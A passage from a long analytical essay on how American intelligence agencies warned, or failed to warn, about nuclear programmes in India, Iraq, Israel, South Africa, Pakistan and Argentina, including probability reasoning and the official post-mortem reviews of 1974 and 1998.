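A test is more likely after a quiet month under a new government with an army skilled at concealment (4.4 percent) than after a busy month under the old government, when the army worked in the open (3.9 percent). An analyst who knew about the election but not the concealment would put the chance after a quiet month at 1.3 percent, less than a third of the correct figure. The situation was similar in spring 1998, when recent pictures of Pokhran looked ordinary and a party that wanted nuclear weapons had just taken power.

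How much a sign should raise concern depends largely on how often it appears for innocent reasons. If analysts saw a sign in 80 percent of the months with a test but in only 2 percent of the others, seeing it would raise the estimated chance of a test that month from 1 percent to 29 percent. The instrument cables of 1995 were probably closer to this kind of sign than trucks or bulldozers were, and the army took care to bury its cables in 1998. Several weak signs can together provide strong evidence, but only if they have separate causes. Trucks, tents and tyre tracks may all come from the same army exercise.

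Analysts have to guess some of these numbers. India had tested only once before 1998, in 1974, so nobody could measure how often its preparations would be visible. But analysts could have gone through old photographs and counted how often Pokhran looked busy in months without a test.

### The price of acting

Even at 17 percent, a test is unlikely. Whether that chance justifies a warning depends on the loss that acting would cause and the loss it might prevent. Call the chance of a test *p*, the loss caused by acting *C*, and the loss that acting would prevent *L*. A government that acts loses *C* whether or not a test was coming, while one that does nothing loses *L* only if the test comes, an average loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* divided by *L*.

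*L* is only the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose, again for illustration, that a test would do 1,000 units of harm and that a protest from the president would stop one planned test in five. The protest prevents an average of 200 units of harm when a test is coming. If protesting also does 20 units of harm by straining relations and giving away clues, the president should protest when the chance of a test is above 10 percent.

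A closer look at the site costs much less, say 1 unit. If it would uncover real preparations half the time, and a protest would then stop one test in five, it would save an average of 100 units when a test is coming, leaving aside the cost of the protest. The closer look is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a test is above 1 percent. In a quiet month with a new government and a skilful army, the chance is 4.4 percent, which would justify examining more pictures but not telephoning the prime minister.

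Using the same threshold for every response would work badly. The agency in this example is watching an army that worked in the open under the old government. If the agency warned the president whenever it saw activity, it would send about 25 warnings in ten years, about 24 of them false, and officials would soon stop reading them. If it waited to look harder until a test was more likely than not, it would hardly ever look in time.

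The rule does not specify who should choose the values of *C* and *L*. In principle, analysts should report the probability and leave officials to weigh the consequences, because elected leaders, not analysts, answer for a quarrel with India. But an analyst who sees fences coming down at a test site at 3 a.m. has to decide whether to wake somebody, which means using a threshold even if nobody has written one down. The analyst may also weigh the consequences differently from the president, since waking a senior official for nothing is embarrassing, while a missed test is usually the fault of many people.

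Sometimes no probability is high enough to justify a warning. If Jeremiah was right that better intelligence could not have averted the 1998 tests, *L* for a protest that spring was close to zero. A study published by the CIA found that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to take effective action against proliferation.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002, and the first mistake contributed to the second. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found a much larger programme than the agencies had known about. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, a paper written to argue for missile defences, cites the major parts that the agencies had missed. Ifri's *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011) also lists Iraq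 among the discoveries that surprised analysts. Inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, which few analysts had expected anyone to use again. American engineers had used these large electromagnetic machines in the Second World War and later abandoned them.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015) quotes the passage as an example of a government seeing a bomb programme that did not exist. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Charles Duelfer, who led the later search for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

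Analysts in 2002 had some reason to distrust a lack of evidence. Iraq had hidden a large programme before, had misled inspectors and was still not cooperating fully. Bollfrass adds that it was probably being deliberately vague to deter Iran. But if analysts assume that a government can hide everything, a lack of evidence will never reassure them and their estimate will stay where it started, which for Iraq after 1991 was high. The same suspicion would have helped analysts watching the Pokhran test site in 1998.

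Knowing whether a site is monitored by inspectors or only by satellites can help tell the two cases apart. An army can bury cables to hide them from satellites, but hiding a uranium plant from inspectors who can walk in and take samples is harder. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002, a month after the estimate. By March 2003 the IAEA had reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

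Suppose analysts took "probably" to mean 70 percent, and thought the inspectors had a 60 percent chance of finding a programme if there was one. When the inspectors found nothing, the analysts should have lowered their estimate to 48 percent. If they thought the inspectors had only a 10 percent chance, they should have lowered their estimate only to 68 percent. The argument would then have been about how good the inspectors were, and a few more months of inspections could have helped to settle it.

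The cost of acting, *C*, was also far higher than at Pokhran. A 70 percent chance of a secret programme easily justified sending in inspectors. An invasion had a much higher *C*, so it was justified only if the probability was much higher or the loss it would prevent was much greater. The estimators could not decide for the president how great that loss would be.

### How the last mistake changes the next warning

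Iraq made American analysts cautious. Bakich (2019), in *Article Review 119*, describes the political scientist Cullen Nutt's theory that intelligence agencies judge evidence according to their most recent serious failure. They accept weaker evidence and reach conclusions sooner after missing a threat, but demand more proof after a false alarm.

Nutt's best evidence is Syria, which began building a secret reactor with North Korean help in the early 2000s. According to Nutt, Israel and the United States started with much the same information. Israeli intelligence had recently missed Libya's nuclear programme, and it pursued its suspicions about Syria urgently. The CIA watched the same site closely but held to its view that Syria's nuclear ambitions had not changed. In 2007 the Israelis gave the Americans photographs of the reactor taken inside the building. Even then, American officials had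 only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme.

Bakich points out a case that does not fit the theory. American intelligence failed badly in missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, so its analysts should afterwards have been quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They remained sceptical, while political and defence officials believed in the links. A past failure may therefore affect some offices more than others. Where it does have an effect, the agency changes its threshold for warning because of what happened in another country, although the harm from a false alarm about Syria had little to do with Iraq.

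American judgments about Iran show how much can depend on which threshold analysts are describing. In 2007 the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, a finding that President George W. Bush called "eye-popping", according to the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that Iran was still not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one, though its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. That June President Trump dismissed her assessment, saying he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. Days later American forces attacked three Iranian nuclear sites. Gabbard was describing whether Iran had decided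 to build a bomb, and Trump how quickly it could build one after deciding. Both statements could be true, and a government that expects only a few weeks between a decision and a bomb may act on even a low probability that the decision has been made.

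## Warning when there may be no test: Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and Argentina

Analysts could check their estimates about India against its nuclear explosions. Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons without openly testing one, and Pakistan could make them about ten years before it tested. Argentina built a secret uranium enrichment plant but most likely never had a weapons programme. Without a test as evidence, analysts had to judge whether these countries had stopped hedging. Some judged correctly, but their governments preferred not to disclose the finding.

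### Israel: a reactor found two years late

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, began looking for a way to build a nuclear industry that could make explosives. Two years later France secretly agreed to supply a plutonium-producing reactor, which Israel built near Dimona in the Negev desert. Digging had begun by 1958, but American officials did not work out what the site was until late 1960. Documents published by the National Security Archive, with commentary by Burr and the historian Avner Cohen, show that the US government had several clues before then.

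In April 1958 David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. The Americans assumed he meant a one-megawatt research reactor that an American company was supplying for Soreq. The State Department then filed the report under general research, where anyone tracing Israel's nuclear work was unlikely to find it. The mistake was understandable, because the Soreq reactor was real, and Shimon Peres, who ran the Dimona project, had largely shut Bergmann out of it.

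A better clue arrived in June 1959, when Norway's foreign ministry told an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission that Norway had agreed to sell heavy water to Israel. The ministry did not give the quantity, which was 20 tons, but any purchase of heavy water suggested a second reactor because the Soreq reactor used ordinary water. The American embassy in Oslo sent a record of the conversation to Washington, where it reached only mid-level officials until December 1960, when senior officials first saw it.

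In the summer of 1960 an American businessman heard about the reactor from an Israeli oil executive and told the US embassy in Tel Aviv. In September the American ambassador, flying nearby in a helicopter, asked about the construction site, and an Israeli official told him it was a textile plant. On 2 December the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together the agencies' nuclear specialists, reported that Israel was building a large reactor and a plant to separate plutonium.

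The committee reviewed the delay in its *Post-Mortem on SNIE 100-8-60* (31 January 1961), named after the first special estimate on Dimona. It concluded that the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier. They had received the important reports but lost some and failed to connect the rest. According to Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, the committee recommended more intelligence collection on proliferation worldwide, more sharing between agencies, and fuller reporting on the political reasons a country might want the bomb.

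Some participants later gave a less innocent explanation. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that U-2 spy planes had photographed the excavations in 1958 and that analysts had thought the site was probably nuclear. He said his superior showed the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react. If Brugioni was right, Washington failed to act on what it knew. But his account rests on memory, while the Oslo memo and its routing slip survive, and the records of December 1960 show that officials were surprised and angry.

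The delay in discovering Israel's reactor project probably mattered more than the missed warnings about India. In 1958 Israel still depended on France for the reactor and on Norway for the heavy water, and Washington could have pressured both. Cohen and Burr think the project might not have survived if Washington had discovered it a year or two earlier.

### Visits that found nothing

American analysts gave a reasonable strategic warning once they knew about Dimona. The CIA's *The Outlook for Israel* (1961) stated that Israel "may have decided" to build weapons and had at least decided to put itself in a position to build them promptly. American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969, and their reports made the danger look smaller.

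Israel had built the separation plant underground, six storeys deep. Before each visit, Dimona's staff spent weeks disguising other parts of the site. Its director told the visitors that Dimona was training Israelis for a future in nuclear power. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) compares the visitors' findings with what is now known.

| Visit | What Israel did that year | What the visitors concluded |
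|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | Had the separation plant complete | No near-term possibility of a weapons programme |
| April 1966 | Began making weapons-grade plutonium | Most probably a research reactor |
| April 1967 | Assembled its first two or three devices, just before the June war | No separation plant existed or was under construction |

The visits were also too far apart. A reactor like Dimona makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At the 24 megawatts Israel declared, running 300 days a year, it would make about 7 kilograms a year, close to the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first weapon. In the fifteen months between the 1965 and 1966 visits, it could have made about 9 kilograms. The visitors considered 3 kilograms a "bare possibility".

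The scientists who visited Dimona were guests on a tour, unlike the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq. Members of the 1969 team complained that their own government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

Several people suspected the truth. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met senior Israelis in January 1965 and told the embassy he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel had finished or nearly finished a separation plant and could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks. Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, doubted the timing but wanted the next visiting team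 to check the rest. Cohen and Burr could not establish whether that team, which went in April, ever saw the report.

No outsider is known to have learned of the 1967 devices until 2017, when a participant's testimony was published after his death. Even a well-informed analyst might have been waiting for Israel to explode a device or announce that it had weapons. *Consequences of Israeli Acquisition of a Nuclear Capability* (1963), by the CIA's Office of National Estimates, defined acquisition as doing either, and by that definition Israel has still not acquired nuclear weapons.

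### A secret that Washington helped to keep

American officials did not recognise how far Israel's nuclear programme had advanced until 1968 and 1969. In September 1969 the State Department advised President Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", according to documents in another National Security Archive collection. Some of Nixon's senior officials wanted to stop the programme, but Nixon would not pressure Israel by delaying deliveries of Phantom fighter jets.

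On 26 September Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. Historians have no record of the conversation, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test a weapon, declare one or make the programme visible, and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing her. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, some of whom were still trying to schedule one in June 1970.

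Meir had promised to avoid a test and a declaration, both of which outsiders could have detected. Without either, the public had to rely on disclosures to learn what American intelligence knew. In 1975 a congressman asked what the government knew. The CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, but State Department officials wanted a vaguer answer, because a leak "would have the effect of fact" in the Middle East. Outsiders got their best evidence in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, described the plant to a British newspaper. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

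### South Africa: a test site without a test

In August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the Soviet Union had found a nuclear test site in South Africa. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) reports that he asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging. He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. The site, Vastrap, was in the Kalahari Desert and had two shafts 750 feet (about 230 metres) deep. According to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, the Americans seem to have had similar satellite pictures but did not tell Britain until after Brezhnev's letter.

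A cable held by the Wilson Center shows that South Africa's foreign ministry told its embassies that the country had no intention of developing a weapon and that "there will not be any nuclear explosive testing of any kind". The statement about weapons was false, though the promise about testing may well have been true. South Africa closed the test site and went on enriching uranium.

South Africa did not need a test because it chose a simple design. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and the physics is so reliable that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without testing the design first. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, dates South Africa's crash programme to 1973 and counts six weapons that aircraft could deliver. The government ended the programme in 1989 and took the weapons apart. In a March 1993 speech, President F.W.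 de Klerk told parliament about both the arsenal and its destruction, and IAEA inspectors checked his account.

Lavoy finds that American estimators were right in 1966 about South Africa's motives but wrong to think it would need "substantial outside help". Later the agencies watched the enrichment plant at Valindaba as well as Vastrap. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) reported that CIA papers released that year showed the agency believed South Africa had run a weapons programme since at least the mid-1970s. It also reported that Washington had never publicly said South Africa could make a bomb. History News Network's *Apartheid Regime's Nuclear Weapons Program Eluded Outside Investigators* says that American intelligence failed to penetrate the programme. These accounts are consistent if the agencies knew South Africa was building weapons but had little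 inside information about its decisions or arsenal.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

Two years after Vastrap closed, an American satellite may have detected a real test. The Vela satellites monitored the atmosphere for the double flash of a nuclear explosion: a brief burst of light, a dip as the shock wave hides the fireball, and then a longer burst. On 22 September 1979 a Vela recorded a double flash somewhere around the South Atlantic. President Carter wrote in his diary that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

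Experts first leaned towards a test. In *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, Burr and Cohen (2016) published a CIA panel's finding that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion. The physicist Richard Garwin offered to bet two to one on a test. But the satellite was more than two years past its design life, the double flash had some unusual features, and the Air Force's sampling flights found no fallout. If the flights had a 50% chance of finding debris from a small explosion over a remote ocean, their failure should have reduced Garwin's odds to even.

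Carter had strong reasons to hope for another explanation. An Israeli test would have obliged him to consider sanctions against Israel six months after he had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt. It would also have broken Meir's promise to Nixon. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, recalled a State Department official warning him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a test.

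In late October Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, asked eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the signal, and limited them to technical questions. They concluded that it was "probably not from a nuclear event" and suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite. One member, Wolfgang Panofsky, later called this a "scotch verdict", meaning that a test was not proven, a weaker claim than "probably not".

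In 1980 the Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds from that day to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, which South Africa controls. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the signals were unique to nuclear explosions at sea and called the panel's report a "whitewash". In 2017 Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer also found the flash consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to *The Vela Incident*.

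An interagency study of December 1979 is not further evidence of a test, because the National Security Council had asked for the flash to be assumed to be a nuclear explosion, as the Wilson Center's note on the Director of Central Intelligence's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* (1979) explains. The evidence as a whole favours a test, but the laboratory's report was still secret when Burr and Cohen wrote. If the flash was a test, Israel is more likely to have been responsible. The CIA papers released in 1990 attributed it to South Africa, but Burr and Cohen report that American nuclear specialists understood even then that South Africa lacked the skill to make so small an explosion.

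### Pakistan: what counted as having a bomb

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, ordered work on a bomb in January 1972, weeks after India defeated Pakistan in war. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, later brought home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could probably make a weapon, although historians disagree about when it first had one. Its scientists tested the explosive parts of a device with a core that could not produce a nuclear explosion. Distant seismic stations cannot detect such "cold tests".

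In June 1981 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported signs that both India and Pakistan were preparing for a full test, as Bollfrass notes in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*. The bureau was probably right about India, where army engineers had started digging deep shafts at Pokhran that February. Its analysts judged that both governments wanted to keep the option open. That was more accurate than a prediction of imminent tests would have been, since neither country tested for another seventeen years.

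American law gave officials a reason to be careful in what they said about Pakistan's nuclear program. Congress had barred aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without accepting full international inspections, and President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the ban. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 then allowed aid to continue only if the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

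Under that wording, a government that keeps a bomb's core apart from its other components arguably does not possess a device, even if it is past the threshold by Levite and Dalton's standard. US presidents certified every year through October 1989 that Pakistan did not possess one, although Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, had said in 1987 that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished.

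In October 1990 President George H.W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, and most aid ended. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan twenty months earlier, so Pakistan's help was worth less to Washington. American officials also believed that Pakistan had taken new steps towards a weapon that year. Both changes made certification less likely, and it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

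The agencies' own knowledge was incomplete, so concealment by political leaders does not fully explain the warning failure. Bollfrass wrote in Good Authority that American intelligence underestimated Pakistan's abilities even though Pakistan's leaders were open about wanting the bomb. British and American intelligence watched Khan when he started out importing equipment, but they still underrated his progress. Pakistan settled the question of whether it could build a bomb by testing on 28 May 1998.

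### Argentina: a secret plant without a bomb

By the late 1970s Argentina appeared to be on its way to a bomb. It had shown interest in "peaceful" nuclear explosions, refused to sign the NPT, and resisted international safeguards on its nuclear plants. In 1978 its military government started building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. About a dozen people knew of the whole project. Between 1980 and 1982 Argentine scientists also tried to make plutonium metal, the form used in bombs.

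Bollfrass nonetheless thinks that Argentina probably never meant to build weapons. The plant's layout was poorly suited to making bomb-grade uranium, and its product was more likely fuel for naval reactors. Some historians still believe that Argentina wanted the bomb and gave it up under American pressure. The secrecy is consistent with their view, but a nationalist government that resented American controls on nuclear exports might also have wanted secrecy to keep Washington from blocking another project.

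Foreign analysts reached mostly sensible conclusions without knowing about the plant. In 1974 West German intelligence named Argentina as the third non-industrialised state, after Israel and South Africa, that could build a bomb fairly quickly. It expected Argentina's first power reactor to produce about 80 kilograms of plutonium a year. If Argentina could separate the plutonium, that would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. In May 1979 the British found no evidence that Argentina intended to build weapons. In 1982, after Argentina lost the Falklands War, American estimators judged that a bomb "probably would not be worth the effort".

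The president announced the plant in November 1983. Two years later the CIA asserted that it had known of the plant since 1981, but its earlier assessments had not mentioned the plant. A former Argentine official said that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site because of satellite pictures, and that the Argentines had camouflaged everything and given him a false tour. The Americans may therefore have found the building without learning what it was for.

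Knowing the secret plant's purpose might have made the American estimate worse. Many scholars later treated the plant as proof that Argentina wanted weapons, and analysts in 1982 could easily have done the same. Secrecy did little to distinguish Argentina from India, since India built its plutonium plant in the open and then exploded a device. Both countries also refused the NPT as unfair, so refusing it did not distinguish them either.

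Three other signs were more useful at the time:

- **Bomb material.** India had been separating plutonium on a large scale since the 1960s, and no inspectors regularly watched its main source. Argentina had separated only small amounts in a laboratory. In 1985 West German intelligence noted that all the spent fuel then available to Argentina was under international safeguards.
- **A dangerous rival.** India had lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Argentina competed with Brazil mainly for prestige, and Brazil barely reacted to the news of Pilcaniyeu.
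- **Work on explosives.** India had a team designing a device and later a test range. Bollfrass describes nothing similar in Argentina.

Analysts could assess the first two from fairly open information. The lack of reports about explosives work was only mildly reassuring, because American intelligence had missed India's device before 1974. A comprehensive nuclear agreement between Argentina and Brazil settled most of the remaining doubts in 1991.

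### What a test site could show

The table compares the four countries by threshold. It treats the Vela flash as unresolved.

| Country | Decision | Finished weapon | Test | Declaration | Test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Sought the option from 1955; date of the order to build unclear | Just before the June 1967 war | None acknowledged | None | None known |
| South Africa | 1973, by Lavoy's dating | Six by 1989 | None acknowledged | 1993, after dismantlement | Found in 1977 |
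| Pakistan | 1972 | 1980s, year disputed | May 1998 | May 1998 | Signs by 1981 |
| Argentina | Probably none | None | None | None | None known |

South Africa's test shafts at Vastrap were 230 metres deep in an empty desert and had few innocent uses, so Washington and Moscow agreed within days on what they were and protested. The protest stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build its weapons in workshops that looked like any other from above. Without test preparations to watch, foreign governments had lost their clearest sign of its progress. In Pakistan, test preparations were a good indication of what the government wanted but a very poor one of when it would act.

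Analysts had no test site to watch in Israel or Argentina. Both countries had a secret plant and a government that resisted inspection, and satellite pictures could not show that Israel was making bombs and Argentina probably was not. The two countries differed in what they did with the plutonium or uranium they produced, which only inspectors with real access or a source inside the programme could have discovered.

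Better intelligence would have helped in only some of these cases. The agencies did not know about Dimona in 1959, Israel's devices in 1967 or the purpose of Pilcaniyeu, although they could have learned about Dimona from their own files. After 1969 the US government knew enough about Israel and chose to stay silent. It also said less in public than it believed about South Africa, and probably about Pakistan, so its public statements are a poor guide to what its analysts had found. After the Vela flash, Carter's officials had both real doubts about the signal and good political reasons not to resolve them.

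## Learning from a missed warning: the official reviews and their results

India announced its tests in 1974 and 1998, so American intelligence agencies had to explain to their government why they had missed them. The director of central intelligence ordered a review each time, and the 1998 reviewers found many of the same faults as the 1974 reviewers.

### Ten days to review the failure of 1998

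George Tenet, the director in 1998, gave David Jeremiah ten days to report, according to Best. Jeremiah had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He worked with several intelligence officers and a colleague from private business, and took comments from all the agencies involved.

Richelson noted in 2006 that the report was still classified, and that the government had released only a list of recommendations on analysis, collection, staffing and organisation. Jeremiah explained some of them at his press conference on 2 June 1998, and warned reporters that leaving out the secret ones would distort the balance of the report. The public version may therefore make the failure look more like a problem of analysts' thinking, and less like a problem of satellites and agents, than the full report does.

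His simplest advice was that the agencies needed more people to read photographs and reports, more training for them, and better tools for searching what the satellites and listening stations collected. This was hard to get, Best explains, because officials find it easier to justify an expensive collection system than the salaries of people to examine what it collects.

### Outside experts and contrary arguments

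Jeremiah wanted the agencies to regularly consult outside specialists on a country, including people from that country. He also wanted them to bring in experts on methods of analysis at turning points such as the BJP's election. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) explains that these experts would join country specialists in "red teams" to look for weak assumptions and mirror-imaging. Someone would argue for a different conclusion from the same evidence the regular analysts used, then check it against further evidence.

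The CIA already had a method for doing this. Davis describes how Doug MacEachin, who ran the agency's analysis from 1993 to 1995, introduced it after the agencies failed to foresee Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Analysts list the assumptions that support a forecast, the events that could undermine each assumption, and the early signs that the forecast needs changing. An analyst who expected no Indian test in March 1998 might have written something like this:

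| Assumption | What could undermine it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions will deter India | Leaders decide that a later test would cost more | Officials worrying about the test ban treaty's 1999 conference |
| Coalition partners will restrain the BJP | The BJP keeps them out of the decision | Ministers who seem not to know the government's nuclear plans |
| Pokhran will look unusually busy before a test | The army has learned what satellites can see | Senior scientists missing from their laboratories |

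Collectors can act on the last column even if nobody changes the forecast. That would have been the main benefit in 1998, when most analysts had good reasons to doubt that a test was close.

Outside experts might not have helped much. Marshall Bouton was the kind of specialist Jeremiah had in mind, and he too expected the BJP to be cautious. Best adds that Western academics who trained intelligence analysts had tended to view India with some uncritical sympathy. Consulting only such people would have confirmed the agency's existing view. It would have needed to seek out dissenters such as Andrew Koch, who had warned in 1996 that the treaty was pushing India towards a test.

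Arguing the contrary case can also become a routine that changes nothing. Jeremiah expected some CIA analysts to say that they had already done what he was recommending and had still reached the same answer as in the previous decade. The practice had been proposed long before his report. Shryock (1977) recalls in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* that the review of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war proposed a systematic way to present the views of "devil's advocates".

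A contrary argument can also be accepted and turn out to be wrong. Shryock, who had a large part in running the reviews of the 1970s, describes a February 1975 meeting where the agency heads were about to approve an estimate on the Middle East. One of them cited some very recent reports, and the group rewrote a key judgment to say that Arab forces might attack Israel within days. No attack came. Shryock's office recommended that the agency heads send a challenged estimate back to its analysts for checking, but the recommendation had no effect. Testing a contrary view against other evidence, as Jeremiah insisted, would guard against the same mistake.

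### Who directs the collectors

Separate American agencies run the satellites, the listening stations and the human sources. Jeremiah wanted them to work as a "system of systems", in which a clue from one redirects the others. For example, if the embassy in New Delhi had reported in April 1998 that several nuclear scientists had left home without saying where they were going, the listening stations could have searched for communications about their travel, and the satellite operators could have asked for more pictures of Pokhran.

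This requires someone with the authority to reassign equipment and people. The director of central intelligence ran the CIA, but the secretary of defense controlled the budgets of the agencies responsible for satellites, imagery and eavesdropping. Military commanders also had priority for much of these agencies' work, and Jeremiah thought commanders with troops in the field sometimes received more coverage than they needed. Only the director and deputy director were responsible for all the agencies, and Best notes that they spent most of their time on the CIA. Jeremiah therefore asked for a manager below them who could hold every agency to the director's priorities.

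He also wanted to change how the agencies ranked their targets. They watched every subject in "rogue states", while India's nuclear programme had to compete for attention as one subject in a friendlier country. Under his proposal, the agencies would rank urgent subjects in friendlier countries more equally with those in rogue states.

Congress had already passed much of this remedy. A law signed in October 1996, after two broad reviews of American intelligence, strengthened the director's power to set collection priorities. It also created a deputy to manage the agencies as a group, with three assistants. But the director resigned that winter, his successor took office only in July 1997, and the White House objected to having the Senate confirm the assistants. The Senate confirmed Joan Dempsey, the first deputy under the law, in May 1998, the month of the tests.

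### What became of the advice of 1974

The public findings of the two reviews match closely:

| Problem | Review of 1974 | Review of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | No sense of urgency about India | "Rogue states" took precedence |
| Satellite pictures | Analysts did not ask interpreters to examine film they had requested | Too few people to examine the pictures |
| Human sources | More needed | "Seriously limited" almost everywhere |
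| Coordination | Agencies left the work to one another | No manager below the top two could direct all the agencies |
| Analysis | New approaches needed | Analysts assumed that Indians would reason as Americans would |

Similar findings do not always mean that the agencies ignored the earlier advice. A better procedure could have fixed the problem in 1974, when analysts failed to send a request, but not the staff shortage in 1998. Coordination, however, was nearly as weak in 1998 as it had been in 1974.

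The agencies responded to the 1974 review. That July, Daniel Graham, who had ordered it, proposed a committee to plan how to collect intelligence on each country that might build a bomb. Richelson found a January 1975 memo that lists five recommendations and nine actions taken in response, with three more blacked out. Shryock also recalls some success in changing what collectors looked for and who did the collecting. The reviewers had pointed out that once a country is technically ready, the decision to test is political, so reactor specialists alone were unlikely to learn of it.

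But in October 1976 another internal study, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community*, found that the officials who set priorities for collection and analysis still did not know how much policymakers cared about proliferation. The National Security Archive concludes from the study that the 1974 recommendations had little impact. The study also cited John Deutch, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had questioned in work for the Defense Department whether the agencies were "adequately focused and tasked" on proliferation. Deutch later became director of central intelligence, and his resignation in 1996 helped delay the new law.

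The 1976 study is better evidence than Shryock's recollection because it examined the agencies as they then were, while Shryock wrote from memory about a programme he had helped to run. The January 1975 memo contradicts the study less than it seems to, because an agency can complete nine actions without changing what its staff work on each day. Only senior policymakers could make proliferation a real priority, and the reviewers had no power over them.

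By then the agencies had also stopped producing such reviews. Shryock's office completed seven between December 1973 and September 1975. A House committee under Otis Pike obtained some of them by threatening a subpoena and used them to attack the agencies. Many intelligence officers already thought the reviews were self-flagellation, and the programme ended that autumn. Managers have a reason not to order candid reviews, because critics can use them against the agency.

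Reviews in the 1970s had more effect when they led to narrow, practical changes. The review of the 1973 war led to the "Alert Memorandum", a brief warning that senior officials would read, and the agencies issued more than twenty by the summer of 1975. Another review examined Cambodia's seizure of the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* in May 1975. The first urgent message reached Washington at about 5:30 a.m., but duty officers were unsure what it meant and reluctant to wake their superiors, so the president did not hear for about two and a half hours. The reviewers told the operations centres to call one another as soon as such a message arrived, and Shryock's office then overhauled the system for sending them. That system would not have helped in the early hours of 11 May 1998, when analysts had no urgent message from the field and somebody had to recognise that a picture was urgent.

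### What changed after 1998

In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), Tenet accepted all of Jeremiah's recommendations and asked Dempsey to write an action plan for each. But in May 1999 the CIA's inspector general reported that managers and analysts were still giving too little attention to testing their assumptions. Davis writes that the inspector general blamed pressure to be quick, brief and decisive. Such pressure leaves analysts little time to argue the opposite case.

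The CIA then consulted more outsiders and made more use of red teams and of rival teams working on the same question. It also started a monthly workshop on these methods and added them to its course for new analysts. The agencies' joint plan, the National Intelligence Production Board's *Strategic Investment Plan*, promised common training requirements for fiscal year 2001 and devoted chapters to working with collectors and using outside analysis.

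None of this shows that warnings improved. Davis, writing for the CIA's own centre for the study of analysis, admits that neither the agency nor its critics kept a tally of successful strategic warnings. Without one, managers could not tell whether analysts who had attended workshops made better forecasts. The estimators of the late 1950s had at least checked their old judgments against events.

Davis's paper appeared in September 2002, a month before the mistaken estimate on Iraq. The presidential commission that later examined that mistake found that analysts still had trouble stating their assumptions. *Leadership and Management*, a chapter of the commission's 2005 report, described the agencies as a "loose confederation" of 15 separate organisations. By then Congress had created a director of national intelligence with more power over all of them, a stronger version of the manager Jeremiah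 had wanted. The attacks of 11 September 2001 contributed much more to that reform than India's tests did.

### Ten analysts who knew the answer

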